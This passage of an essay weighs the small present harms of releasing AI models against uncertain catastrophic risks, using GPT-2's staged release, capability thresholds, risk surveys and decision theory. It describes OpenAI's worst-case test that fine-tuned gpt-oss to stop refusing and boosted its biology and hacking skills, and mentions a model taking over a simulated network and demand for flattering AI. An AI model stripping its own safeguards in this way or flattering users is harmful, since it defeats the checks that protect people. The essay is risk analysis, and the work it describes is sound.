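The "Mid-2025" in the trial's title also matters. When the trial began, o3 was one of the best models available, with a software horizon of about two hours. Ten months later, Mythos Preview reached at least eight times that. Nobody can calculate how much a gain in software improves a model's help in the laboratory, and the improvement may be small. But nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models, so the reassurance covers only models from mid-2025.

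The first step of the argument, that releasing a text generator does little direct harm, needs a date for the same reason. It was about right for GPT-2 in 2019. It would have been reckless to say of Mythos Preview in April 2026, because AISI had just watched that model take over a network. Clark, whom Willison quotes, draws a comparison with financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Someone who concluded from OpenAI's premature warnings about GPT-2 that text generators are harmless would have been wrong a few years later, with no obvious moment at which to notice the mistake.

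### Capability thresholds

Several developers have tried to define that moment in advance by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability that oblige the company to take stronger precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that allows them to create known biological threats. "Counterfactual" makes this a test of marginal harm, the harm a model adds to what could happen without it.

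A threshold of this kind puts the text generator and the feared system on the same scale. GPT-2 would have fallen far short of the threshold if OpenAI had applied it, and OpenAI did apply the same framework to Astra.

Measuring where a model falls on the scale is harder. Few companies can run a two-month laboratory trial for every release, so they rely on written tests instead. By August 2025, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. That same summer, the people in Hong's trial were getting little measurable help from leading models. OpenAI may still have been right to take the precaution, since waiting for proof of a biological threat would mean acting too late. But a company may treat a model as High simply because it could not rule out that level of capability.

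Existing tools keep improving, so a developer who asks only whether a new model adds much to what people can already download can miss a series of small increases in danger. Fifteen releases that each raise the danger by 5% would together double it. To catch this, a developer also has to compare each model with a fixed standard.

### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made both comparisons before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Testing the model only as released would not have been enough, because groups like CopyCop can use altered versions. Wallace and colleagues therefore altered the model as an attacker might. They first trained it to almost never refuse requests, with little loss of ability. Then they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars for computing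 but could not build such a model from scratch.

In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

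The model was usually better at biology than open-weight models from other developers, by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues had not given those other models the same treatment, so the true margin was probably even smaller. They accepted that the release might slightly increase what people could do with open models, and OpenAI released the model.

This test was much better than watching forums, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, because it measured what a skilled attacker could do before any attacker had the chance. But however thorough the test was, it could not cover training methods that OpenAI did not have in 2025, and attackers can apply those in later years because nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release, although its full account of the results makes it easier for outsiders to judge whether this biased the test.

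The results also give a rough idea of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, a closed model released four months earlier. One comparison in one field is weak evidence, and by August OpenAI already had a closed model that it treated as High. But even a lag of a year or more would mean that a dangerous ability in a closed model is likely to reach the public fairly soon.

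Under the earlier formula, withholding a model prevents harm equal to (*r₁* − *r₀*) × *T*. The lag, *T*, seems no longer than the delay OpenAI won with GPT-2, but *r₁*, the rate of harm once anyone can use the model, has grown. A few months' delay was worth little for a program that wrote passable news stories, but for one that can take over a weakly defended network, it could give many companies time to repair their systems.

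### Can ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that ordinary harms from AI could build up until they produce a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which one extremely powerful system causes a sudden disaster, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

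In her example, set in 2040, propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals have turned household devices into weapons, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven attack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe official information, and countries busy with their own emergencies cannot help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Several of these problems are larger versions of harms that text generators already cause.

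Steady small harms lead to collapse only if society repairs the damage very slowly, or if the harms themselves slow the repair. Suppose AI does *d* points of damage to society each year, on a scale where 100 means collapse, and society repairs a share *q* of the outstanding damage. The damage then settles at *d*/*q*. If *d* is 2 and *q* is 20%, it settles at 10, and the yearly harm can continue forever without disaster. If *q* drops to 2%, the damage eventually climbs to 100, although the yearly harm has not changed. Kasirzadeh expects the harms to slow repair, because they wear away the institutions and trust that people need to repair a society.

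Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing the speed with which COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic supports only half of her case, because it spread disruption everywhere within months but most of the systems it disrupted recovered. To the objection that nobody can track so many interacting harms, she answers that this complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring. That is sensible advice, but for now there is no way to tell whether the damage is building up or settling.

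Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, so that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition from people. He overstates this slightly, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. Still, people have already pushed back against the harms of text generators. Bereaved parents sued, Character.AI stopped open-ended chats with children, and curl's maintainers cancelled their rewards. In the formula, reactions like these keep *q* up. However, Jedlička also thinks that the conflict over AI could itself cause a sudden upheaval, even before any very powerful system exists.

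Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route to the same end. People could lose their influence over economies, cultures and governments without any machine trying to seize power. These systems serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that relies on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, regardless of who wins the next election. As AI takes over more work and more decisions, that reason weakens, and so do deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice.

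*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that people would still own the capital. If machines do all the work, the income goes to their owners, and governments could tax it. Power might pass to a small number of owners and officials, but it is hard to see how those at the very top would lose theirs if they had truthful AI advisers. The notes guess that every human losing power despite well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend). A gradual process would also leave time to respond.

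Defenders of the paper can answer that companies and governments, rather than individuals, run most AI systems. An AI that faithfully serves a company's interests may not serve those of its customers or even its shareholders. The essay also finds the theory more convincing in its strongest form, in which people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down bad news, sellers compete to supply it, and those who want the truth become a shrinking minority. People who grow attached to a chatbot because it is always positive are a small example of this demand.

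The objections make gradual loss of control by all humans look less likely than its proponents suggest, but they leave concentrated power as a serious possibility. Neither theory implies that GPT-2 was dangerous. Kulveit's process requires AI that can do most human work, and GPT-2's share of the damage in Kasirzadeh's would have been too small to measure. The theories matter for later models in the series, because they make a popular model's everyday harms part of the catastrophic risk. Anyone deciding on a release who ignored those harms to focus on precedent would overlook some of the danger that the precedent was meant to prevent.

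### What if language models are a dead end?

Some researchers deny that continuing the series will produce anything close to the systems Shlegeris had in mind. Jedlička notes that the field's best-known figures differ widely. One of them, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little information about how the physical world works. He thinks machines will have to learn that in another way before they can plan as people do.

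OpenAI's graph cannot refute LeCun's claim that next-word prediction is a dead end, because its straight lines show only that models keep getting better at prediction. A model trained on endless railway timetables would keep getting better at predicting timetables and would learn little else. METR's time horizons are stronger evidence against him because they measure completed work, but most of that work consists of well-defined software tasks. It is also unclear how much LeCun's claim covers. The agents of 2026 have learned from trial and error with tools as well as from text, so next-word prediction could be a dead end by itself but still be a useful first stage in training more capable systems.

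Even if LeCun is right, the argument's second step, that later AI systems could do vastly more harm, would still hold. Shlegeris spoke of more powerful AI systems without saying how anyone would build them, and LeCun expects other methods to succeed where language models fail. The worst dangers might come later, but some serious ones could come sooner, since Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network without matching human intelligence in general.

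The third step, that people's handling of a weak model affects how they handle dangerous systems, would be weakened more, and how much depends on which link its defenders have in mind. Technical lessons might not transfer. A worst-case test that works by retraining a language model could be useless for a machine built on other principles. Shlegeris's link would hold up better, because laboratories can rush to release a dangerous system of any design, and a custom of patience would still slow them down. Leahy's would too, since researchers can go on praising or mocking caution when the technology changes. Zelikman hoped that the attention around GPT-2 would lead to laws. A law written for language models would miss the systems that LeCun expects to replace them, unless it defined the systems it covers by what they can do.

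## How can a small present harm be weighed against a large uncertain one?

Shlegeris told Leahy that GPT-2's direct harm was small compared with the risks from far more powerful AI. Few people would dispute that, but it gives a developer no reason to withhold anything. Withholding or releasing GPT-2 could at most have changed the risk from future AI slightly, and only that change belongs in the comparison. Similarly, a driver with a broken brake light should compare the price of a new bulb with the deaths it would prevent, not with all the deaths on her country's roads.

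### The right comparison

The usual way to compare a likely small harm with an unlikely large one is to calculate the expected harm of each choice by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. By this measure, a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths is equivalent to 10 certain deaths.

For a release decision, let *D* be the extra direct harm that release would cause and *L* the loss in a catastrophe. Let *p*(release) and *p*(withhold) be the probability of that catastrophe after each choice. If release makes a catastrophe more likely, this effect outweighs the direct harm only when

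[*p*(release) − *p*(withhold)] × *L* > *D*.

The break-even difference in probability is therefore *D*/*L*. Suppose, for illustration, that release would cause 50 deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the two effects are equal when release raises the probability of catastrophe by 6.25 in a billion. If it would kill 1 million, release has to raise the probability by 5 in 100,000, which is 8,000 times as much.

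Leahy thought both effects counted against release, so he didn't need to know which was larger. The comparison matters when the effects conflict. Zellers thought that releasing models early would make people safer, and anyone who agrees has to weigh that gain against the direct harm. *D* can also be negative. If a chatbot prevents more suicides than it causes, a developer who withholds it as an example of caution should believe that the example will save more lives than the chatbot would.

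### A worked example

A developer might withhold a weak model to set an example. For this to make a catastrophe less likely, other developers have to notice, a norm has to form and last until dangerous systems exist, and the norm then has to reduce the danger. All the values below are invented.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Other developers notice the decision | 0.5 |
| A norm forms, if they notice | 0.3 |
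| The norm lasts long enough to matter | 0.1 |
| Share of the catastrophic risk that the norm removes | 1% |
| Catastrophic risk without the norm | 5% |

Multiplying the five values gives 7.5 in a million. With 8 billion lives at stake, that is 60,000 expected deaths prevented, or 1,200 times the 50 direct deaths.

This assumes that the norm helps, but it could also do harm, for instance if repeated false alarms led people to ignore warnings. Suppose the developer is 55% sure that the norm would lower the risk, and thinks that otherwise it would raise the risk by the same amount. The expected benefit is then 0.55 − 0.45, or a tenth of the original effect, which is 6,000 fewer expected deaths. At 50%, the expected benefit would be zero, however many lives were at stake.

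The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| No change | 60,000 |
| The developer is only 55% sure of the direction | 6,000 |
| The catastrophic risk is 0.38% instead of 5% | 4,560 |
| The norm removes 0.01% of the risk instead of 1% | 600 |
| The catastrophe kills 1 million people instead of 8 billion | 7.5 |

Only the last change brings the total below 50 on its own, but the first three together bring it to about 5, and none of them is far-fetched. The direction of the effect and the share of risk removed matter most, because the direction can reverse the answer and the share could be almost any small number. Raising the chance that other developers notice matters much less, since going from 0.5 to 1 only doubles the result.

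Nobody appears to have measured any of the first four values or the direction of the effect, and estimates of the fifth are opinions. Long chains of uncertain numbers are also hard to interpret. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting competition, Bates warns that averages mislead when the numbers could be wrong by several factors of ten. Suppose the share of risk that the norm removes is equally likely to be 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001%. The average is about 0.34%, but there is a two-in-three chance that the true share is at least 30 times smaller. Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths still has to use the average, but nearly all of it comes from the 1% guess, so that guess most needs evidence.

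### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

With 8 billion lives at stake, the break-even difference in the probability of the end of the world is six in a billion, which is too small for anyone to rule out. Someone who favours caution can therefore argue that releasing a weak model might raise the probability by that much, but someone who favours openness can argue the same about withholding it.

Philosophers call a decision that goes wrong in this way a Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will keep his promises. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, and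 the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replied that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promise grows. If his trust falls faster than the promise rises, no promise will be large enough to persuade him. This reply works against a mugger who can name any sum, but less well against the one in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub who asks for a pint and doesn't claim to have magic powers. The stranger relies on plausible facts about how many people may live in the future, and on the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action affects them.

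That version is uncomfortably close to the argument about GPT-2. Anyone who counts future generations can make *L* much larger than 8 billion. If a catastrophe would prevent a million billion future lives, changing its probability by 5 in 100 trillion counts as much as 50 direct deaths. At that point almost any decision, even a trivial one such as what to name the model, could matter more for its remote effects than for its direct ones.

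Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that refusing such gambles on principle has a drawback. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years and works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks sensible because it multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket promises an unimaginably long life but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

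There are three ways to judge the devil's offers. On a reckless theory, one should take all of them. On a timid theory, one may refuse at least one exchange, however much larger the prize and however small the extra risk. The third option is to deny that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find recklessness and timidity both implausible, and note that the same problem arises with losses, such as years of suffering, as with gains.

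Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues for accepting gambles with a tiny chance of enormous benefit. In his main example, a donor has $2,000 and will certainly save one person from malaria if she spends it on bednets. She could instead fund research with a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson admits that a donor who chose the research would almost certainly let somebody die for nothing, and that he intuitively recoils from this. But he doubts that people's intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match is one in 100 as when it is one in a million.

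He also thinks the alternatives are worse. Suppose happy lives add less and less value as more of them exist, so total value has a ceiling and no prize can be big enough to justify a wild gamble. Then whether a gamble is worth taking today could depend on how many people lived well in ancient Egypt, because their lives used up some of the room below the ceiling. That seems absurd, since nothing anyone does now can affect them. The argument remains disputed. Russell (2021) examined arguments of this kind in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, and Wilkinson defended a version against Russell's objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

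A developer can decide about a weak model without settling this, because 7.5 in a million is not tiny by the standards of the debate. It is 75 billion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger. A disease that killed 7.5 people per million would kill 450 in a country of 60 million, and the health ministry would take it seriously. The entry on *Pascal's mugging* at the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good as effectively as possible, compares work on existential risks to voting in an election. A single vote is very unlikely to decide the result, but many people think it is worth casting because so much depends on the outcome.

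The comparison with voting is a good answer to the charge that all such reasoning is a Pascal's mugging. But a voter can estimate her chance of deciding an election from polls and past results, and no comparable record exists for release decisions. The figure of 7.5 in a million is therefore only as reliable as the guesses behind it, and a person who wants a particular answer can adjust those guesses to get it.

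### How reliable are the estimates of catastrophe?

The 5% risk is the one value in the example that many people have tried to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that all such estimates are guesses. An insurer can work out a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth, even though nobody has seen it happen, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

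Data on the harm AI has already done cannot provide a reliable estimate of the risk from far more capable systems. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend based on deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe current technology, and people are worried about later systems. For the same reason, GPT-2's harmless record is weak evidence about the risk of a future catastrophe.

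A forecaster's past success does not help much either, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. Two people forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she hugely overstates the rarest risks. Showing that she is the worse forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone who is excellent at predicting elections could therefore be wrong about extinction by a factor of a thousand, and nobody would notice.

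The estimates vary enormously. The first two rows below come from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. The others come from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 result, and *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the blogger Hanania, gives the spread for the latest survey.

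| Forecasters | Lower quarter below | Median | Upper quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 2022 | about 0% | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | – | 5% | – |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 1% | 10% | 25% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The tournament question covered extinction by 2100, while the 2023 survey question set no date and covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts collected the newest figures in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The 1,489 people who answered this question did so before a model had taken over a simulated company network.

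Only about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in the latest survey. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the median is too high, and if they were less likely to reply because they thought the survey pointless, it is too low. The choice of respondents can matter a lot. At a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median answer to nearly the same question was around 50%. An article in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, also objected to the way AI Impacts framed its questions. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that it randomly gave people different versions of the question, and that in 2023 every version had a median of 5% or 10%. This is a fair answer to the objection about wording, but it doesn't show what the people who did not respond think.

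*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and their median answer was 10.0%. Nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts gave. But the models learned from overlapping text, which probably included articles about these surveys, so their agreement may be little better evidence than a single answer.

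Some people who put a number on the risk admit that little supports it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, called a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk. Three mathematics professors put it at 60–80% by 2050, others thought it low, and still others said too little was known to give a figure (Omni, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

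A decision about releasing a model requires an estimate of how much the release would change the risk, which even a perfect estimate of the total risk does not provide. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made this point about policy in general. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop deflecting them. Similarly, a commenter on Hanania's post suggested that some AI optimists may expect governments to restrict AI. Their low estimates of the risk would then depend on precautions and could not show that precautions are unnecessary.

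The survey figures also don't fit the formula exactly. Speaking on Washington State's public affairs channel, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarised the researchers' median as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). But the survey question also covers a permanent loss of human control that some or most people might survive, so multiplying the answer by 8 billion deaths exaggerates the expected number of deaths, though losing control for ever would be a terrible harm too.

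Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers. They prefer policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", and they call restrictions unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Another reader objected that uncertainty also counts against this claim, and asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. This is a strong objection, because a developer who releases a model acts as if the added risk were acceptable, even if she never states a probability. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus adds that stated probabilities let others check who predicts well. That is true of forecasts about AI progress over the next few years, but the thought experiment with the two forecasters shows why it fails for extinction.

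In the example, the precedent can outweigh the direct deaths even at a risk the critics would consider low. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an American official who considered herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which implies a risk near 0.015%. At that level, the precedent still prevents 180 expected deaths, more than the 50 direct ones. If the developer is only 55% sure that the precedent would lower the risk rather than raise it, the number falls to 18. At these values, the answer depends on how sure the developer is of the direction, although people argue far more about the size of the risk.

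### Who bears the harm?

Adding up expected deaths ignores who dies. Suppose openness turns out to be the safer practice, so that releasing a model causes 50 deaths now but lowers by 7.5 in a million the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. If everyone on Earth is equally likely to be among the 50, release adds 6.25 in a billion to each person's chance of dying and subtracts 7.5 in a million. Each person's overall risk falls by the same amount, so it is hard to see who could object.

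Now suppose that all 50 deaths fall among one million lonely teenagers who confide in chatbots. Release raises each teenager's chance of dying by 50 in a million and lowers it by 7.5 in a million. The total for humanity is almost the same as before, but release now leaves each teenager more likely to die. The teenagers could reasonably object that some of them would die to make other people safer.

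If release lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 7.5 in a million, the chance that it prevents one is about one in 133,000, so the 50 people will almost certainly have died for nothing. A defender of expected harm can reply that society makes many such decisions, about roads, medicines and power stations as well as AI, and that following the averages saves more lives overall. This reply is persuasive when the averages come from data, but much weaker when they rest on a guess about the effect of a precedent.

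Governments accept some deaths for the general good. For example, they approve vaccines that seriously injure a few people. But most people who take a vaccine gain some protection, and many countries compensate those it injures. A company that releases a chatbot seldom offers compensation in advance, and it earns money from the users it puts at risk.

The victims are also unknown when the company decides, so a release seems more like setting a speed limit than pushing somebody off a bridge. Once the product is in use, however, the company's monitoring may show that a particular user it could help is planning suicide. It would be monstrous to neglect that user because a long-term effect on AI norms had a larger expected value. The formula may therefore be a reasonable guide to general release policy, but not to how a company should treat people it already knows are in danger.

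Precautions can also be unfair to the people they restrict. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of limits on open models, which would require people and companies to give up some of the benefits of those models because of a speculative future risk. They think a government owes those people a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. This argument applies more strongly to laws than to a company's decision not to publish its own model.

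### Does anyone have to choose?

Full release and complete secrecy are rarely the only options. Suppose, again with fictitious numbers, that full release would cause 50 deaths and save 30 people through useful advice. Withholding the model looks better by 20 lives. But if the company ran the model as a monitored service, it might cause 5 deaths and save 25 people, which is better than either. The company could also set an example of caution for other developers by keeping control of its model and watching for harm. Once the weights are public, the company can no longer limit the model to a monitored service.

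The same precautions often guard against both catastrophe and everyday harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts, over several rounds, to rate 24 risks from AI, from familiar present-day harms to unprecedented ones. It counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. With practical precautions, only five stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks but also inequality and unemployment.

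These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and they seem high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks surely overlap, and a $100 billion loss is much more likely than a million deaths. Still, the experts evidently did not think society must neglect one kind of harm to reduce the other.

Much of the danger from AI comes from events worse than a single death but short of human extinction. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported forecasts of how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had put extinction by 2100 below 1%. Comparing 50 deaths with 8 billion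 leaves out everything in between, including the events these forecasters consider most likely. Making a model harder to use for hacking reduces the risk of ordinary theft, a major blackout and perhaps something worse.

Critics who think the two concerns compete worry mostly about attention. The Scientific American article reports the complaint that speculative scenarios distract society from discrimination, lost privacy and violations of workers' rights. TVW describes sceptics who add that fear of doomsday could produce rules that favour the largest companies, and quotes LeCun as calling centralised control of AI the biggest danger. But people who worry about catastrophe may also worry about nearer dangers. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Alliancy's *L'IA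 menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 38% of respondents considered malicious use the main danger of the next ten years, and another 28% chose harms to the economy, institutions and the distribution of power. These two groups make up about two-thirds of the sample, so they must include at least some of the researchers who gave catastrophe a 10% chance or more.

Work on present harms and work on future risks still conflict when staff or money is scarce. A company with one team of testers may have to choose whether to spend the next month on biological weapons or on conversations with suicidal users. It could hire a second team, and a company with billions in revenue has little excuse not to. A university group or a small open-source project may be unable to, and would then have to neglect one danger for a while.

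## Does the handling of a weak model shape the handling of stronger ones?

The estimate of 60,000 prevented deaths depended on guesses about whether a norm of caution would form and last. Developers have since withheld models far stronger than GPT-2, so those guesses can now be compared with some history.

### How a precedent could work

Leahy said that researchers customarily mocked anyone who did not publish everything, and that the first laboratory to hold something back would be mocked the most. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee whom Shevlane interviewed, said the company knew the reaction would be "awful".

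Once enough people have seen one laboratory delay a release, they may come to expect caution, and the next laboratory to delay should face a smaller penalty. Companies may then hire staff to review releases and give them written procedures to follow, so that caution no longer depends on anyone remembering GPT-2.

Shevlane's interviews include early signs that OpenAI was influencing other organisations. Cameron thought OpenAI had talked about misuse so loudly and for so long that the subject had "entered the incentive structure" of other organisations. In March 2019, OpenAI staff and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and campaign groups, organised a dinner about publication. The guests disagreed about whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. But one guest, who had recently designed the review process at a major laboratory,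 left keen to look into adding such a check.

The norm also has to hold when a delay becomes expensive. Suppose that delay costs a laboratory *r* in reputation and *c* in lost business, and that it will bear a total cost of *w* for the sake of safety. It waits if

*r* + *c* < *w*.

A norm of caution reduces the mockery a laboratory faces for withholding a model. This can change the laboratory's decision if withholding would lose it little business, but not if the lost business alone outweighs its reasons for withholding. GPT-2 was not a product, so OpenAI lost almost no business by withholding it. The 2019 precedent is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would withhold its best-selling model.

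### Why one careless developer is enough

A norm could be valuable even if every laboratory meant well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of people who all want the best for everyone, any one of whom can take a step that affects the rest. If each person acts on her own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because the most optimistic person can act alone and is the one most likely to have overestimated the benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner valued the item more than anyone else did and so may have paid too much.

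Suppose releasing a model would do more harm than good, and each of *n* groups has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Groups able to release | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone. If ten groups agreed to release the model only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to about one in 6,800. Real groups would gain less, because they read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes. A custom of slow release is a much weaker version of the principle, because it gives other groups time to object but leaves each group free to publish.

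By the same arithmetic, a weak norm achieves little. If it halves each group's chance of releasing the model, from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least one of ten groups releases it is still about 40%. If nine groups comply and the tenth has already decided to publish, the norm at most delays the release.

All this assumes that release is a mistake. If Zellers was right that defenders need early access, having ten independent groups guards against too much caution, because only one of them has to see the benefit. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, defends acting alone and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors admit history does not clearly support their principle.

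For open-weight models there is still a reason to lean towards waiting, because a group can end a delay later but cannot take back weights it has published. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, makes this point but warns that applying it strictly would also block useful technology, since nobody can rule out every misuse.

### Who followed OpenAI in 2019?

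In October 2019, the law professor Crootof wrote that OpenAI's example had already influenced several developers. Shevlane later asked some of them why it influenced them and found other developers it had influenced.

| Developer | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Any copy of GPT-2 larger than OpenAI had released | Fairness to OpenAI, whose work it had borrowed |
| AI21 Labs, an Israeli company | Versions of its model above 345 million parameters | Respect for colleagues who had "thought hard about these issues" |
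| Grover's developers | Their largest model, except from researchers who asked | Not wanting to "rub people the wrong way" |
| Nvidia | The weights of its 8.3-billion-parameter model | Fear of bad publicity, according to Cameron |

The last column does not include fear of the models themselves. AI21 said publicly that people were overemphasising the danger of fake news, and Zellers told Shevlane that he was not worried about Grover. Leahy, too, withheld his copy of GPT-2 while still doubting that the model was dangerous. This lack of fear is better evidence of a norm than fear would have been, because a developer who thought its model dangerous might have held it back without any example to follow.

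But they gave up very little. Hugging Face assumed that OpenAI would soon publish the full model anyway. Nvidia sells the chips people use to train models, so it gained by publishing its training code and had little to gain by giving away a finished model. Grover's developers sent their largest model to researchers who emailed them, after Zellers looked up the sender's name on Google, and they published the kind of training code that OpenAI had withheld. They released the largest Grover to everyone in September, a month before Crootof cited them as an example of restraint.

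The two Brown University students and the Salesforce researchers did not follow OpenAI's example at all. The students had emailed GPT-2's developers for technical advice and received no answer, and they never contacted OpenAI's policy team. The Salesforce researchers argued that scientists could not be relied on to police themselves. They consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, who gave them a list of questions but did not recommend releasing the model. Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

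Even so, Salesforce's researchers spent a good part of their paper and blog post defending the release, which they would hardly have needed to do when the custom was to publish everything. Because of OpenAI, a company might now have to justify releasing a model, though doing so was still acceptable.

Google's commercial interests also worked against the norm. Its cloud division gave free computing time to Leahy and to the Brown students, one of whom told Shevlane that papers on large models advertised Google's chips. The division wanted the students to release their model quietly because it did not want headlines about Google handing out "lots of dangerous compute". A few months later, other Google researchers withheld the weights of a chatbot because they were still assessing its risks.

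Shevlane considers the staged release a partial success. It gained a few months, and companies followed OpenAI's example more readily than universities did. Company managers can stop a paper from being published, but universities have little power to do so. One major AI conference in 2020 accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations, and more than half of the papers had only academic authors. Not all of those organisations could have built a model like GPT-2, but the staged release could have been undermined if just one or two had built and released one.

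### What changed with GPT-3?

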